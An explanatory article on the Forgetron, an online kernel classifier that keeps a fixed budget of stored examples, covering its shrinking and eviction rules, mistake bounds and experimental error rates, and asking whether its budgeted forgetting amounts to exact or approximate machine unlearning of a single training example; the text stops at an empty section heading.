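# Can the Forgetron's budgeted forgetting remove one training example's influence?

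## What do online learning and machine unlearning each try to do?

The Forgetron is an algorithm for online learning, in which training examples arrive one at a time and the model may change after each. Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer presented it in *The Forgetron* in 2005 and gave the full analysis in 2008. The algorithm stores a limited number of examples, gives older ones less weight each time it errs, and drops the oldest when the store is full. Machine unlearning, a younger field, tries to remove a particular training example and its effects from a trained model when somebody requests it. Researchers in both areas speak of "forgetting", so an algorithm that forgets by design looks like a candidate for handling these requests.

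### Learning from a stream

In each round of online binary classification, the algorithm receives an instance x, such as an email or an image of a handwritten digit, and predicts one of two labels, +1 or −1. It then receives the true label y and may use the pair (x, y) to change its model before the next round. The measure of success is the number of wrong predictions across all rounds, with no separate test at the end. Dekel and colleagues make no assumption about how the sequence of examples arises.

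The model is a function f that turns an instance x into a number. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the absolute value of f(x) is the confidence of the prediction. Multiplying f(x) by the true label y gives the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A margin of −0.5 means a wrong prediction with confidence 0.5.

To compute f, the algorithms discussed here use a kernel, a function K that measures how similar two instances are. The review *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains that K must equal the dot product of the two instances after some mapping has carried them into another space, the feature space. That space can have infinitely many dimensions, but the algorithm needs only the values of K and never has to compute positions in it. Kernels are useful because a flat boundary in the feature space can correspond to a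 curved one among the original instances. In their experiments, Dekel and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for two identical instances and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

The kernel Perceptron, which dates from 1964, is the simplest online algorithm of this type and the one from which the Forgetron descends. Its model is

f(x) = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over the examples in store. Dekel and colleagues call these stored examples the active set. An example with label +1 raises the score of instances similar to it, and an example with label −1 lowers it. The active set starts empty, so f is zero everywhere at first. After that the rule is short: if the margin on the current example is zero or less, the algorithm adds the example to the active set. If the margin is positive, the model stays as it was.

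A small case shows an update at work. Let the instances be arrows of length 1 in the plane and let K be the ordinary dot product, which for such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. The first arrow, x₁, points along 0° and has label +1. Since f is still zero, the margin is zero, which counts as a mistake, and x₁ enters the active set. The second arrow, x₂, points along 60° and has label −1. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so f(x₂) = 0.5. The prediction is +1, the margin is −0.5, and the algorithm stores x₂ as well. The model is now

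f(x) = K(x₁, x) − K(x₂, x).

The score at x₂ has gone from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which has the correct sign. The update also lowered the score at x₁ from 1 to 0.5, which is still correct but with half the confidence. Suppose a third arrow arrives at −60° with label +1. Its score is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so the prediction is correct and the algorithm does not store the arrow.

With this kernel, the algorithm doesn't need to store both arrows. It could subtract x₂ from x₁, keep only the resulting arrow, and update it after each later mistake, so it would never need to store more than two numbers. With the Gaussian kernel, the sum generally can't be condensed this way, so the algorithm has to store every example in it.

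### The cost of storing every mistake

Because each mistake adds one example, the size of the kernel Perceptron's active set at any moment equals the number of mistakes so far. How large it gets depends on the data. Dekel and colleagues give the standard guarantee, which compares the algorithm with any fixed classifier g of the same general form, even one that somebody picked with the whole sequence in hand. Provided that K(x, x) is never more than 1, the number of mistakes M satisfies

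M ≤ ‖g‖² + 2 Σ ℓₜ.

Here ‖g‖ is the norm of g, a measure of its size, and ℓₜ is its hinge loss in round t, which is zero if g has a margin of at least 1 on that round's example and 1 minus the margin otherwise. For the three arrows above, the smallest g with a margin of at least 1 on all of them is the arrow (1, −√3), whose squared norm is 4. The Perceptron is therefore guaranteed to make at most four mistakes, however many times the three examples are repeated, and it actually makes two. The active set stops growing on data like this, where some g has zero hinge loss on every example.

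When the stream contains wrong labels, no g of modest size can have a comfortable margin everywhere, and the sum of losses rises with the length of the sequence. Dekel and colleagues drew 10,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds in the plane and flipped each label with a probability of 5 per cent. The Perceptron misclassified 9.56 per cent of the points, so it ended up storing about 960 of them. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, it misclassified 18.16 per cent and stored about 1,800. A small number of examples would be enough to describe the simple boundary between the two clouds, so most of the stored examples were there because of the flipped labels.

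The effect was similar on real data. The researchers used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and split the ten digits into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways. Averaged over these problems, the Perceptron's error rate was 6.08 per cent, which means it stored about 3,650 images.

A growing active set takes up memory, which is limited on the small devices Dekel and colleagues had in mind, such as mobile telephones and autonomous robots. It also slows prediction, because the algorithm must compare each new instance with every member of the set. Towards the end of an MNIST run, a single prediction takes more than 3,000 kernel evaluations, while the first few took almost none. If the algorithm keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds. An algorithm meant to run indefinitely cannot sustain this growth, and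 the usual remedy is a budget, a fixed upper limit on the size of the active set. Once the set is full, a new example can enter only if an old one leaves.

### Training data inside the model

A kernel Perceptron stores raw training examples, so anyone who copies the model also copies the images, emails or personal records in its active set, along with their labels.

*How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes some models as containing personal data "by design". Its example is the support vector machine, a kernel classifier that also keeps selected training examples. Under the guidance, a developer who erases somebody's record from a training set does not have to erase every model that learned from it, unless the model itself contains the record or allows others to infer it.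 A model that stores examples falls under this exception, and the ICO warns that erasure may then be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. The ICO adds that such cases should be rare, because only a very small percentage of the training set ends up in the model. This is too optimistic for the kernel Perceptron, which stores a share of examples equal to its error rate, about one in five on the census-income records that Dekel and colleagues tested.

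### Why people ask for deletion

In the European Union, the request can rest on a legal right. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" when certain grounds apply. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists grounds including data that are no longer necessary for their original purpose, withdrawal of consent where no other lawful basis exists, and unlawful processing. The right is not absolute, and the ICO notes the same of the British equivalent.

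Regulators can also act without a request from the person concerned. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) says that if a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, national authorities may order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

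Companies sometimes delete a whole model, which is a blunt remedy. The Next Web, in *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), reported that the facial-recognition company Clarifai had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the models trained on them. OkCupid had handed over the photos in 2014 without its users' knowledge and in breach of its own privacy policy. The deletion followed a settlement between OkCupid and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. It is unclear how often American companies will face such demands. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quoted FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

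The law is only one source of requests. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), an early paper on the problem, also gives security as a reason to unlearn. An attacker can make a malware or spam detector miss real threats by slipping false examples into its training data. In one case, 3 per cent of wrong labels was enough to reduce detection significantly. Once the operator finds the planted examples, he or she also has to remove their effects from the detector. The paper's third reason is usefulness. After a friend borrowed a laptop from a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the owner's phone kept showing him news about the programme for some time. Deleting the search record did not stop it. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) adds another reason, copyright violations that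 are discovered only after a model is in use.

### Retraining as the yardstick

The *Jeopardy!* story illustrates the technical problem, because the record was gone but the system had already computed other things from it. Cao and Yang call everything that a system derives from a piece of data the data's lineage. Unlearning in their sense has to reverse the effects on the model as well as delete the record.

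The simple way to remove an example's influence is to delete the example from the training data and retrain from the beginning. Because the example plays no part in training the new model, nobody has to trace its effects or prove that they are gone. The field therefore judges faster methods by comparing them with retraining. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) calls retraining the "gold standard", and Lu and colleagues use the same phrase.

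Retraining a model to remove an example can take too much time and computation. Cao and Yang report that retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, on a real dataset to remove a single polluted sample took more than a day, and the detector remained exposed in the meantime. Lu and colleagues describe retraining for each request as often impractical for large systems. Most research on unlearning therefore looks for procedures that need less computation but produce the same model, or one provably close to it. Most earlier methods start from a finished model, but Hu and colleagues study online learning, where the model keeps changing and deletion requests arrive between updates. An example's removal must then hold for everything the model outputs afterwards.

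Some researchers doubt that retraining is the right target. Lu and colleagues consider it needlessly strict because it protects against an attacker who knows all the remaining training data, including data the system never kept. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that it can fail to protect people who did not ask for deletion. For certain tasks, any procedure that meets a standard also met by perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data. Both objections are to retraining as a privacy standard. A model that never had the example is still the natural comparison for judging whether that example affects a model.

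### Two meanings of forgetting

The word "forgetting" thus covers two aims, saving memory and honouring a deletion request. An online algorithm on a budget drops examples because it has run out of memory. Its designers choose the rule for which example to drop, and they are satisfied if the predictions stay accurate. Dekel and colleagues wanted to remove an example "without causing serious damage to the accuracy" of the classifier, so the model can keep useful information from that example without defeating their purpose.

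With a deletion request, a person or a regulator chooses the example to remove. The request may come at any time, and the example may be the newest in the store, the most valuable, or one that the algorithm dropped long ago. Whether the operator has complied depends on how the model compares with the one that training would have produced without the example. Accuracy is still desirable, but it does not establish compliance.

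## How does the Forgetron forget?

The easiest way to hold a kernel Perceptron to a budget B is to drop the oldest stored example whenever the active set would grow past B. Dekel and colleagues call this algorithm the Remove-Oldest Perceptron, and they could not prove a limit on its mistakes. Its weakness is that every stored example keeps its full weight until it is evicted (removed to stay within the budget), so evicting the oldest can change the model's predictions abruptly.

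The Forgetron also evicts the oldest example but reduces its weight first. When the algorithm makes a mistake, it can multiply every weight in the active set by a factor below 1, a step known as shrinking. If this happens often enough, an example has little weight left by the time it is the oldest, and dropping it does little harm to accuracy. Limiting that harm is the only purpose of shrinking. *Memory Constraint Online Multitask Classification* (2012), which adapts the Forgetron to several related tasks at once, likewise describes shrinking as "a way to control the detrimental effect of the removal".

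### The three-step update

The Forgetron's model looks like the Perceptron's, with an extra weight σᵢ between 0 and 1 for each stored example:

f(x) = Σ σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Like the Perceptron, the Forgetron changes its model only after a mistake. It then takes three steps:

1. It inserts the current example (x, y) with a weight of 1. The model becomes f′ = f + y K(x, ·), where K(x, ·) is the function that gives each instance's similarity to x.
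2. It shrinks the model to f″ = φf′, where the factor φ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Every stored weight, including the new one, is now φ times what it was.
3. If the active set holds B + 1 examples, it evicts the oldest.

Since only shrinking changes a weight, the weight of example i at the start of round t is a product:

σᵢ,ₜ = ∏ φⱼ, over all mistakes j with i ≤ j < t.

Each example's weight is a product of factors, none greater than 1. An older example's product includes every factor in a newer example's product, plus others, so the oldest example never has more weight than any other.

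The arrows from the Perceptron example can show the three steps at work. Suppose that the budget is 2 and that φ is always 0.8, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The arrow x₁ at 0° has label +1 and x₂ at 60° has label −1. The algorithm gets both wrong, as the Perceptron did. A third arrow, x₃, then arrives at 90° with label +1. Its score is −0.8 × cos 30° ≈ −0.69, which is another mistake. The weights develop as follows:

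| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first mistake | 0.8 | – | – |
| After the second mistake | 0.64 | 0.8 | – |
| Third mistake, before eviction | 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Third mistake, after eviction | – | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The eviction lowers the score at x₁ from 0.192 to −0.32, a fall of 0.512. Under the Remove-Oldest Perceptron, the same eviction would have lowered it by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. In both cases the model gets x₁ wrong, because three mistakes allow little shrinking. With a larger budget, an example's weight is shrunk many more times before the example is evicted.

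### What no budgeted algorithm can do

The Perceptron's mistake bound holds against any competitor g, however large its norm. Dekel and colleagues show with a counterexample that no kernel algorithm with a fixed budget can have such a guarantee.

With a budget of 2, the algorithm can store at most two of three perpendicular unit vectors, so at least one is always missing from its active set. The kernel is the dot product, which is zero for any two different vectors. An adversary presents a missing vector in every round, so the score is always zero. If the algorithm predicts −1 in that case, the adversary makes the true label +1, and the algorithm errs in every round. Yet the sum of the three vectors is a classifier that scores exactly 1 on each of them and never has any hinge loss.

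For a general budget, the construction uses B + 1 unit vectors at right angles. It defeats any choice of weights and any eviction rule, because it relies only on the fact that B stored examples cannot cover B + 1 directions. The perfect classifier in the construction has norm √(B + 1). A mistake bound for a budgeted algorithm therefore has to exclude competitors of that size, unless it restricts the problem in some other way. Dekel and colleagues restrict the comparison to classifiers with a norm of at most

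U = ¼ √((B + 1) / ln(B + 1)).

For B = 1,000, this limit is about 3.0, while the counterexample rules out only norms of 31.6 and above. In 2008 it was still an open question whether a deterministic algorithm could close the gap. A randomized algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile had already removed the logarithm, but its guarantee covers only the number of mistakes averaged over its random choices. *Ahpatron* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2023) removed the logarithm with a deterministic algorithm. Its guarantee is at least as tight as the Forgetron's and covers norms up to √B/4, or about 7.9 for B = 1,000.

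### The basic rule for shrinking

The Forgetron comes in several versions, which differ mainly in how they choose φ. The basic version sets

φ = min{ (B + 1)^(−1/(2(B + 1))), U/‖f′‖ }.

The first term is a constant that depends only on the budget. The second caps the model's norm. When the model has grown too large, the second term is the smaller one and shrinks the model's norm to exactly U.

With B = 1,000 and a model small enough for the norm cap to have no effect, φ is about 0.9966, so a weight halves in about 201 mistakes. The basic Forgetron shrinks an example's weight 1,001 times before dropping it, once on the mistake that adds the example and once on each of the next 1,000 mistakes, the last of which evicts it. This multiplies the weight by φ^1001, which is 1/√1001, or about 0.032. The norm cap can only make φ smaller, so 0.032 is the most weight an example can have when it is dropped.

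With a smaller budget, weights shrink faster, but an example can still have more weight when it is evicted. With B = 83, the smallest budget the mistake bound covers, φ is about 0.974 and a weight halves in about 26 mistakes. The weight at eviction is at most 1/√84, or about 0.109, which is more than three times the limit for B = 1,000.

These figures are numbers of mistakes, because correct predictions neither reduce the stored examples' weights nor remove any examples. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 201 mistakes take about 4,000 rounds. If the classifier stops making mistakes, its weights stop falling and its oldest example stays indefinitely.

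The norm cap can greatly speed up the decay. Suppose no instance in a stream resembles any other, so that K is 0 between any two of them and 1 between an instance and itself. Every new instance then gets a score of zero, which counts as a mistake. For B = 1,000, the cap first takes effect at the tenth mistake. From the eleventh on, each insertion raises the squared norm of the model from U² to U² + 1, and φ has to be U/√(U² + 1) ≈ 0.949 to bring it back to U². A weight now halves in about 13 mistakes instead of 201. After 100 mistakes, only about 0.5% of it is left, so once the active set is full, nine-tenths of it contributes almost nothing to predictions.

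### The mistake bound

For any budget of at least 83 and any competitor g with ‖g‖ ≤ U, Dekel and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ 2‖g‖² + 4 Σ ℓₜ,

where ℓₜ is again the hinge loss of g in round t. As before, K(x, x) must never exceed 1. The bound is exactly twice the Perceptron's.

The proof tracks ‖f − g‖², the squared distance between the model f and g. The model starts at zero, so this distance starts at ‖g‖². It can't be negative, so it can fall by at most ‖g‖² over the whole run. If every mistake reduced it by at least some fixed positive amount, the number of mistakes would be limited.

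Inserting an example does bring the model closer, provided that g itself handles the example well. Writing out the squares gives

‖f − g‖² − ‖f′ − g‖² = −2y f(x) + 2y g(x) − K(x, x).

On a mistake, y f(x) is zero or negative, so the first term on the right cannot be negative. The last term subtracts at most 1. Since y g(x) is at least 1 − ℓ by the definition of hinge loss, the progress is at least 2(1 − ℓ) − 1 = 1 − 2ℓ. Summing over all mistakes gives M − 2Σℓₜ ≤ ‖g‖², which is the Perceptron's bound. For the Forgetron, the proof must also subtract the progress that shrinking and eviction undo.

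Shrinking moves the model straight towards zero. If its norm is still at least U afterwards, the step has not taken it further from g, because g lies within distance U of zero. If the norm ends up below U, the damage from shrinking is at most ‖g‖² ln(1/φ). In that case the cap was not in force, so ln(1/φ) equals ln(B + 1)/(2(B + 1)). The largest possible ‖g‖² is U², or (B + 1)/(16 ln(B + 1)), and the product of the two is 1/32. U has this form because it is just small enough to limit the damage to 1/32 per mistake for every budget.

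The damage from eviction depends on the weight λ of the departing example and on the margin μ that the model has on it just before it goes. Dekel and colleagues measure it with the function

Ψ(λ, μ) = λ² + 2λ − 2λμ.

A low weight λ keeps Ψ small. So does a high margin μ, because the model is then unlikely to misclassify the example after evicting it. For the Remove-Oldest Perceptron, λ is always 1 and Ψ is 3 − 2μ, so evicting an example strengthens the bound if the margin is above 1.5 and weakens it if below. The proof fails for this algorithm because nothing in it controls the margin.

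The basic Forgetron controls both quantities. Its constant factor keeps λ at or below 1/√(B + 1), and its norm cap prevents the margin from falling below −U. Together these give

Ψ ≤ 1/(B + 1) + 2/√(B + 1) + 1/(2√ln(B + 1)).

The proof requires the right-hand side to be at most 15/32, or 0.46875. It falls as the budget B grows, from 0.4694 at B = 82 to 0.4677 at B = 83, so the minimum budget is 83.

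Shrinking and eviction together undo at most 1/32 + 15/32 = 1/2 of the Perceptron's progress per mistake. Therefore M − M/2 ≤ ‖g‖² + 2Σℓₜ, and doubling both sides gives the bound M ≤ 2‖g‖² + 4Σℓₜ.

The Forgetron's guarantee is conservative. The Perceptron learned the three arrows at 0°, 60° and −60° after two mistakes and needed to store only two of them. The smallest classifier with no hinge loss on these arrows has norm 2. The Forgetron's bound covers a competitor of that norm only when the budget is at least 380, and it then allows eight mistakes.

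Sutskever (2009), in *A simpler unified analysis of Budget Perceptrons*, gave a shorter proof of a similar bound for a simplified Forgetron that uses the same φ on every mistake. He interprets shrinking as L2 regularization, which penalizes a model for its size, and evicting the oldest example as a small error in an otherwise ordinary training step. His analysis also covers competitors that change slowly, which is useful when the right classification drifts over time. *Memory Constraint Online Multitask Classification* notes that no such result was known for the self-tuned version.

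### The self-tuned Forgetron

The basic rule shrinks the model by the same worst-case factor on every mistake, whether or not the departing example matters to the model. It starts with the first mistake, when eviction is still a long way off. Dekel and colleagues found that it performs poorly in practice. The self-tuned Forgetron measures the damage from each eviction and shrinks the model only as much as the proof requires. This version came first and is the only one in the 2005 paper by Dekel and colleagues. The basic rule appeared in 2008 with the full proofs.

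The self-tuned version keeps two counters. M is the number of mistakes so far, and Q is the sum of Ψ over all past evictions. While the active set has room, the algorithm behaves exactly like the Perceptron and every weight stays at 1. Once a mistake forces an eviction, the algorithm picks the largest φ between 0 and 1 for which

Ψ(σφ, φμ) + Q ≤ (15/32) M.

Here σ is the current weight of the oldest example, and μ is the margin of f′, the model before shrinking, on that example. Since Ψ is quadratic in φ, a short formula gives φ directly. The algorithm then adds the new damage to Q. If φ = 1 satisfies the condition, the algorithm does not shrink the model, and the update is the same as the Remove-Oldest Perceptron's.

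The stream of unrelated instances shows how different the two versions can be. With B = 1,000, the self-tuned Forgetron fills its active set in 1,000 rounds without shrinking any weights. On mistake 1,001 it has to evict its first example, which has a weight of 1. The margin is also 1, because no other stored example contributes to the score. Evicting the example at full weight therefore adds Ψ = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 to the running total Q, whose limit is 15/32 × 1,001, or about 469. Each later mistake also adds 1 to Q but only 15/32 to the limit, so the algorithm can evict 882 examples at full weight before Q would exceed the limit. On mistake 1,883 it must set φ to about 0.41, which cuts every stored weight by more than half. The basic version would have shrunk even the first example's weight to practically zero before evicting it.

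The self-tuned version has the same mistake bound as the basic one. Its counters keep the total damage from eviction within 15/32 per mistake by construction, so only the damage from shrinking needs a new argument. Dekel and colleagues show that if a shrinking step leaves the model's norm below U, the oldest example still has a weight of at least 1/√(B + 1) when it is evicted. The algorithm therefore never shrinks more in total than the basic rule allows for. For B = 1,000, the minimum weight in these cases is about 0.032, which is the maximum weight at eviction in the basic version.

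The model state is everything the learner carries into the next round. For the basic Forgetron, it consists of the stored examples, their weights and their order of arrival. For the self-tuned version, it also includes the counters M and Q, because two copies with the same active set but different counters may shrink their weights by different amounts on their next mistake. Both counters summarize the whole run, including evictions from long ago.

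### Greedy removal

A third version doesn't always evict the oldest example. When the active set is full, it computes Ψ for each stored example at its current weight. If the smallest value is at most 15/32, the algorithm evicts the example with that value and skips the shrinking step. Otherwise it uses the self-tuned update and evicts the oldest example. The same mistake bound holds because the proof bounds the damage from an eviction without using the evicted example's age.

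For an example with a weight of 1, the condition Ψ ≤ 15/32 requires a margin of at least 81/64, or about 1.27. With the Gaussian kernel, the example contributes exactly 1 to its own score, and the other stored examples must supply the remaining 0.27. The greedy version therefore searches for an example whose label the rest of the model already predicts correctly. The self-tuned version needs at most B kernel evaluations per round, whereas a direct implementation of greedy removal needs on the order of B². Storing all pairwise kernel values reduces this to B evaluations but requires memory for B² numbers.

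### How well the versions predict

In 2008, Dekel and colleagues compared the versions by online error, the percentage of wrong predictions in one pass through the data. For each dataset, they first ran the Perceptron without a budget and counted the examples it stored. They then let the budgeted algorithms store up to a quarter, half or all of that number.

The MNIST figures are again averages over the 126 splits of the digits, and the researchers treated USPS, a smaller collection of 10,000 digit images, in the same way. ADULT is the set of census-income records. Only 6.21 per cent of its labels are positive, so the researchers drew ten random subsets with equal numbers of both labels and averaged the results. The synthetic data are the two clouds of points with flipped labels, which they generated afresh 100 times. With half the Perceptron's memory, the error rates in per cent were:

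| Dataset | Perceptron, no budget | Basic | Self-tuned | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.08 | 27.05 | 8.62 | 7.78 |
| USPS | 7.73 | 31.95 | 11.03 | 9.78 |
| ADULT | 20.33 | 26.67 | 21.40 | 23.70 |
| Synthetic, 5% of labels flipped | 9.56 | 10.66 | 9.70 | 11.98 |
| Synthetic, 10% of labels flipped | 18.16 | 19.10 | 18.27 | 21.74 |

On MNIST, the self-tuned Forgetron had an error rate of 8.62 per cent with a budget of half the Perceptron's memory, or about 1,800 images. It made about 5,200 mistakes and stored an image after each one, so it evicted well over 3,000 images in an average run. Its error rate was 2.54 percentage points higher than that of the Perceptron, which evicted none. The basic Forgetron was wrong more than three times as often as the self-tuned one. Both versions drop the oldest example and have the same mistake bound, and they differ only in how much they shrink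 the weights of stored examples.

The basic version did badly even when it had room for as many examples as the Perceptron stored. Its error rate on MNIST was then 16.07 per cent, while the self-tuned and greedy versions matched the Perceptron exactly because they never had to evict an example. Until its active set filled up, the basic version differed from the Perceptron only by shrinking, so shrinking must have caused the first extra mistakes. Dekel and colleagues blame the poor results on shrinking factors designed for the worst case.

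ADULT is a harder problem than MNIST, but a memory budget reduces accuracy less on it. With half the Perceptron's memory, the self-tuned Forgetron's error on ADULT was only 1.07 percentage points above the Perceptron's. With a quarter of the memory, its error was 22.31 per cent on ADULT and 11.25 per cent on MNIST, nearly double the Perceptron's error there. The synthetic data show the same pattern. When many of the examples were stored because of noise, discarding some of them has little effect on accuracy. In the 2005 experiments, which used a polynomial kernel instead of a Gaussian one, the Perceptron stored 14,626 census records, and the Forgetron came close to its accuracy with a fifth as many.

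Greedy removal did best on the digits but worse than the self-tuned version on ADULT and the synthetic data. The researchers attribute this to mislabelled examples. Such an example's neighbours mostly have the opposite label, so the model's margin on it is low and its Ψ is high. The greedy rule therefore removes correctly labelled examples and keeps mislabelled ones, which build up in the active set and make its predictions worse. The other two versions remove a mislabelled example after exactly B further mistakes, and an adversary who controls the data cannot make them keep it past that point.

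Orabona, Keshet and Caputo (2008) reported that their later algorithm, the Projectron, predicts better than the Forgetron. It approximates an example with a combination of those already stored instead of discarding it, so it loses less information.

No version of the Forgetron beat the unlimited Perceptron in the 2008 comparison. Dekel and colleagues conclude that shrinking and eviction are best seen as "a type of noise" that interferes with learning, and that a good budgeted algorithm minimizes it. The self-tuned Forgetron limits this noise by letting old examples keep as much weight as the mistake bound permits.

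## What counts as exact removal of one example?

Exact unlearning of an example, here called z, means producing the same model, or the same distribution over models, as training without z.

The Forgetron makes no random choices, so two runs on the same examples in the same order end in the same state. For a deterministic learner like this, removal of z is exact if it leaves the same state as training without z. In the earlier run with a shrinking factor of 0.8, the arrows x₁ and x₂ have weights of 0.64 and 0.8 after two mistakes. Deleting x₂ from the active set leaves x₁ with a weight of 0.64. Without x₂ there would have been only one mistake, and x₁ would have a weight of 0.8, so the removal is not exact. The two models give every instance the same label, because one is a multiple of the other. But on the next mistake, both add the new example with the same weight, and from then on their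 predictions can differ.

Many other learners make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Retraining twice on the same data then gives two different models, so there is no single retrained model to match. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, solved this by comparing probability distributions. Let A be the learning algorithm, D the dataset, D₋ᵢ the dataset without example i, and R the deletion procedure. Removal is exact if, for every D and every i,

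R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) still uses this definition. A deterministic learner is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1.

Even when the distributions with and without z are equal, z may have changed the result of the actual run. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, simplified here to a single bit. A system sets the bit by tossing a coin and flips it whenever somebody sends the message 1. Alice sends a 1 and later asks for its deletion. Without her message, the same coin toss would have led to the opposite bit. But the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either case, so the system can leave it unchanged and the removal is still exact, provided no record of the coin toss survives.

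### Close instead of equal

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, measure it with two numbers, ε and δ. If P is the distribution after unlearning and Q the distribution after retraining, then for every set S of possible outcomes

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ.

When δ is zero, ε limits the factor by which the probability of any outcome can differ between unlearning and retraining. This factor is at most about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 for ε = 1. Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have come from unlearning or retraining. After inspecting it, the observer can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that it came from unlearning if ε is 0.1, and 73.1 per cent sure if ε is 1. Roughly, δ is the probability of an outcome that reveals more than this.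 When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

This tolerance does not help a deterministic learner. If unlearning leaves a weight of 0.7999 where retraining gives 0.8, the unlearned state has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, and the inequality holds only if δ is 1. Methods for approximate unlearning therefore add random noise to blur small differences, but the Forgetron adds none.

Hu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which depends on a parameter α greater than 1:

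D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(θ)/Q(θ))^α] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over models θ drawn from Q. This limits an average of the probability ratios instead of the largest one, and a higher α gives large ratios more influence. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give a conversion: such a bound implies P(S) ≤ e^ε′ Q(S) + δ, with ε′ = ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). For α = 25, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, ε′ is about 0.98.

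The conversion works in only one direction because swapping P and Q changes the divergence. Gupta, Jung and colleagues consider one direction enough in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Their condition rules out outcomes that would strongly suggest the operator did not retrain, and they see no harm in outcomes that strongly suggest retraining.

Definitions also differ in what the deletion procedure may use. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) adopts a definition in which the procedure receives the examples to delete, the current model and stored information about the training data, ranging from nothing to the full dataset. The resulting model is compared with a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure with an empty list of deletion requests, so both models include any noise the procedure adds.

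### Published output or whole state

An operator may publish only a model's predictions and keep its counters and cached computations private. Neel and colleagues distinguish unlearning that covers only the published output from "perfect" unlearning, which covers the entire internal state. The weaker, output-only standard lets them design more efficient methods.

Chourasia and Shah prove that, for any ε above zero, some algorithm meets the output standard at every release and still reveals the deleted record to anyone who sees enough later releases. The record remains in the hidden state, and a little of it leaks with each release. Cohen and colleagues add that an operator who has met only the output standard could later expose the record by publishing the hidden state. A condition on the state itself would prevent this. Ginart and colleagues count stored metadata as part of the model, so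 their equality requirement covers it too.

The whole state is also the right standard for a learner that is still training, because two self-tuned Forgetrons that differ only in their counters can make the same predictions on every instance now but different predictions after their next mistake.

Even a perfect match of states does not guarantee that an attacker learns nothing by comparing the model before a deletion with the model after it. Neel and colleagues point out that the usual definitions do not cover this comparison.

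### An empty turn or a closed gap

"Training without z" can mean two things, depending on what happens to z's place in the stream. In the skip counterfactual, z's round stays empty and every later example keeps its round number. Alternatively, every later example moves up by one round to close the gap. Hu and colleagues choose the skip to avoid this renumbering. They replace z with a symbol, ⊥, and the learner does nothing in that round when it receives ⊥.

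For the Forgetron, the two counterfactuals give the same result. Let sₜ be its state at the start of round t and F its update rule:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

F does not use the round number, because no version's shrinking rule depends on it and the self-tuned version's counters change only on mistakes. If z arrived in round u, an empty turn in that round leaves the state at s_u. The state is therefore the same when the next example is processed, whether that example arrives in round u + 1 or moves up to round u, so that update and every later one are also the same. If the software labels stored examples with their round numbers, the labels will differ, but only the order of the examples affects the algorithm.

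Learners whose step size depends on the round number behave differently. Online gradient descent, which Hu and colleagues study, moves the model a short way in the direction that reduces its loss on the current example. One of their schedules makes the step size proportional to 1/t. A simple case is estimating a number w from a stream of values aₜ with the loss ½(w − aₜ)², for which the update is

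wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − (wₜ₋₁ − aₜ)/t.

A learner that keeps a running average of the values 0, 9 and 6 produces the estimates 0, 4.5 and 5. If the 9 is deleted and its round is left empty, the 6 still arrives in round 3 and moves the estimate a third of the way from 0 to 6, giving 2. If the 6 moves up to round 2 instead, it moves the estimate halfway, giving 3. Only 3 is the average of the remaining values, but both are correct results of training without the 9, under different definitions of removal.

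Large neural networks involve more choices of this kind. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, explains that closing the gap regroups the remaining examples into different batches, which can change the number of updates, the random numbers each batch uses and the rounding. In all four deletion tests on a small language model, closing the gap led to a different final state from leaving it open. Leaving it open also requires a rule for batches that end up empty, and Abdullah X skips the update for them. Running AdamW, a common optimizer, on an empty batch would have a different effect, because AdamW changes its step counter and can shrink the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

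### Many requests, and requests that react to the model

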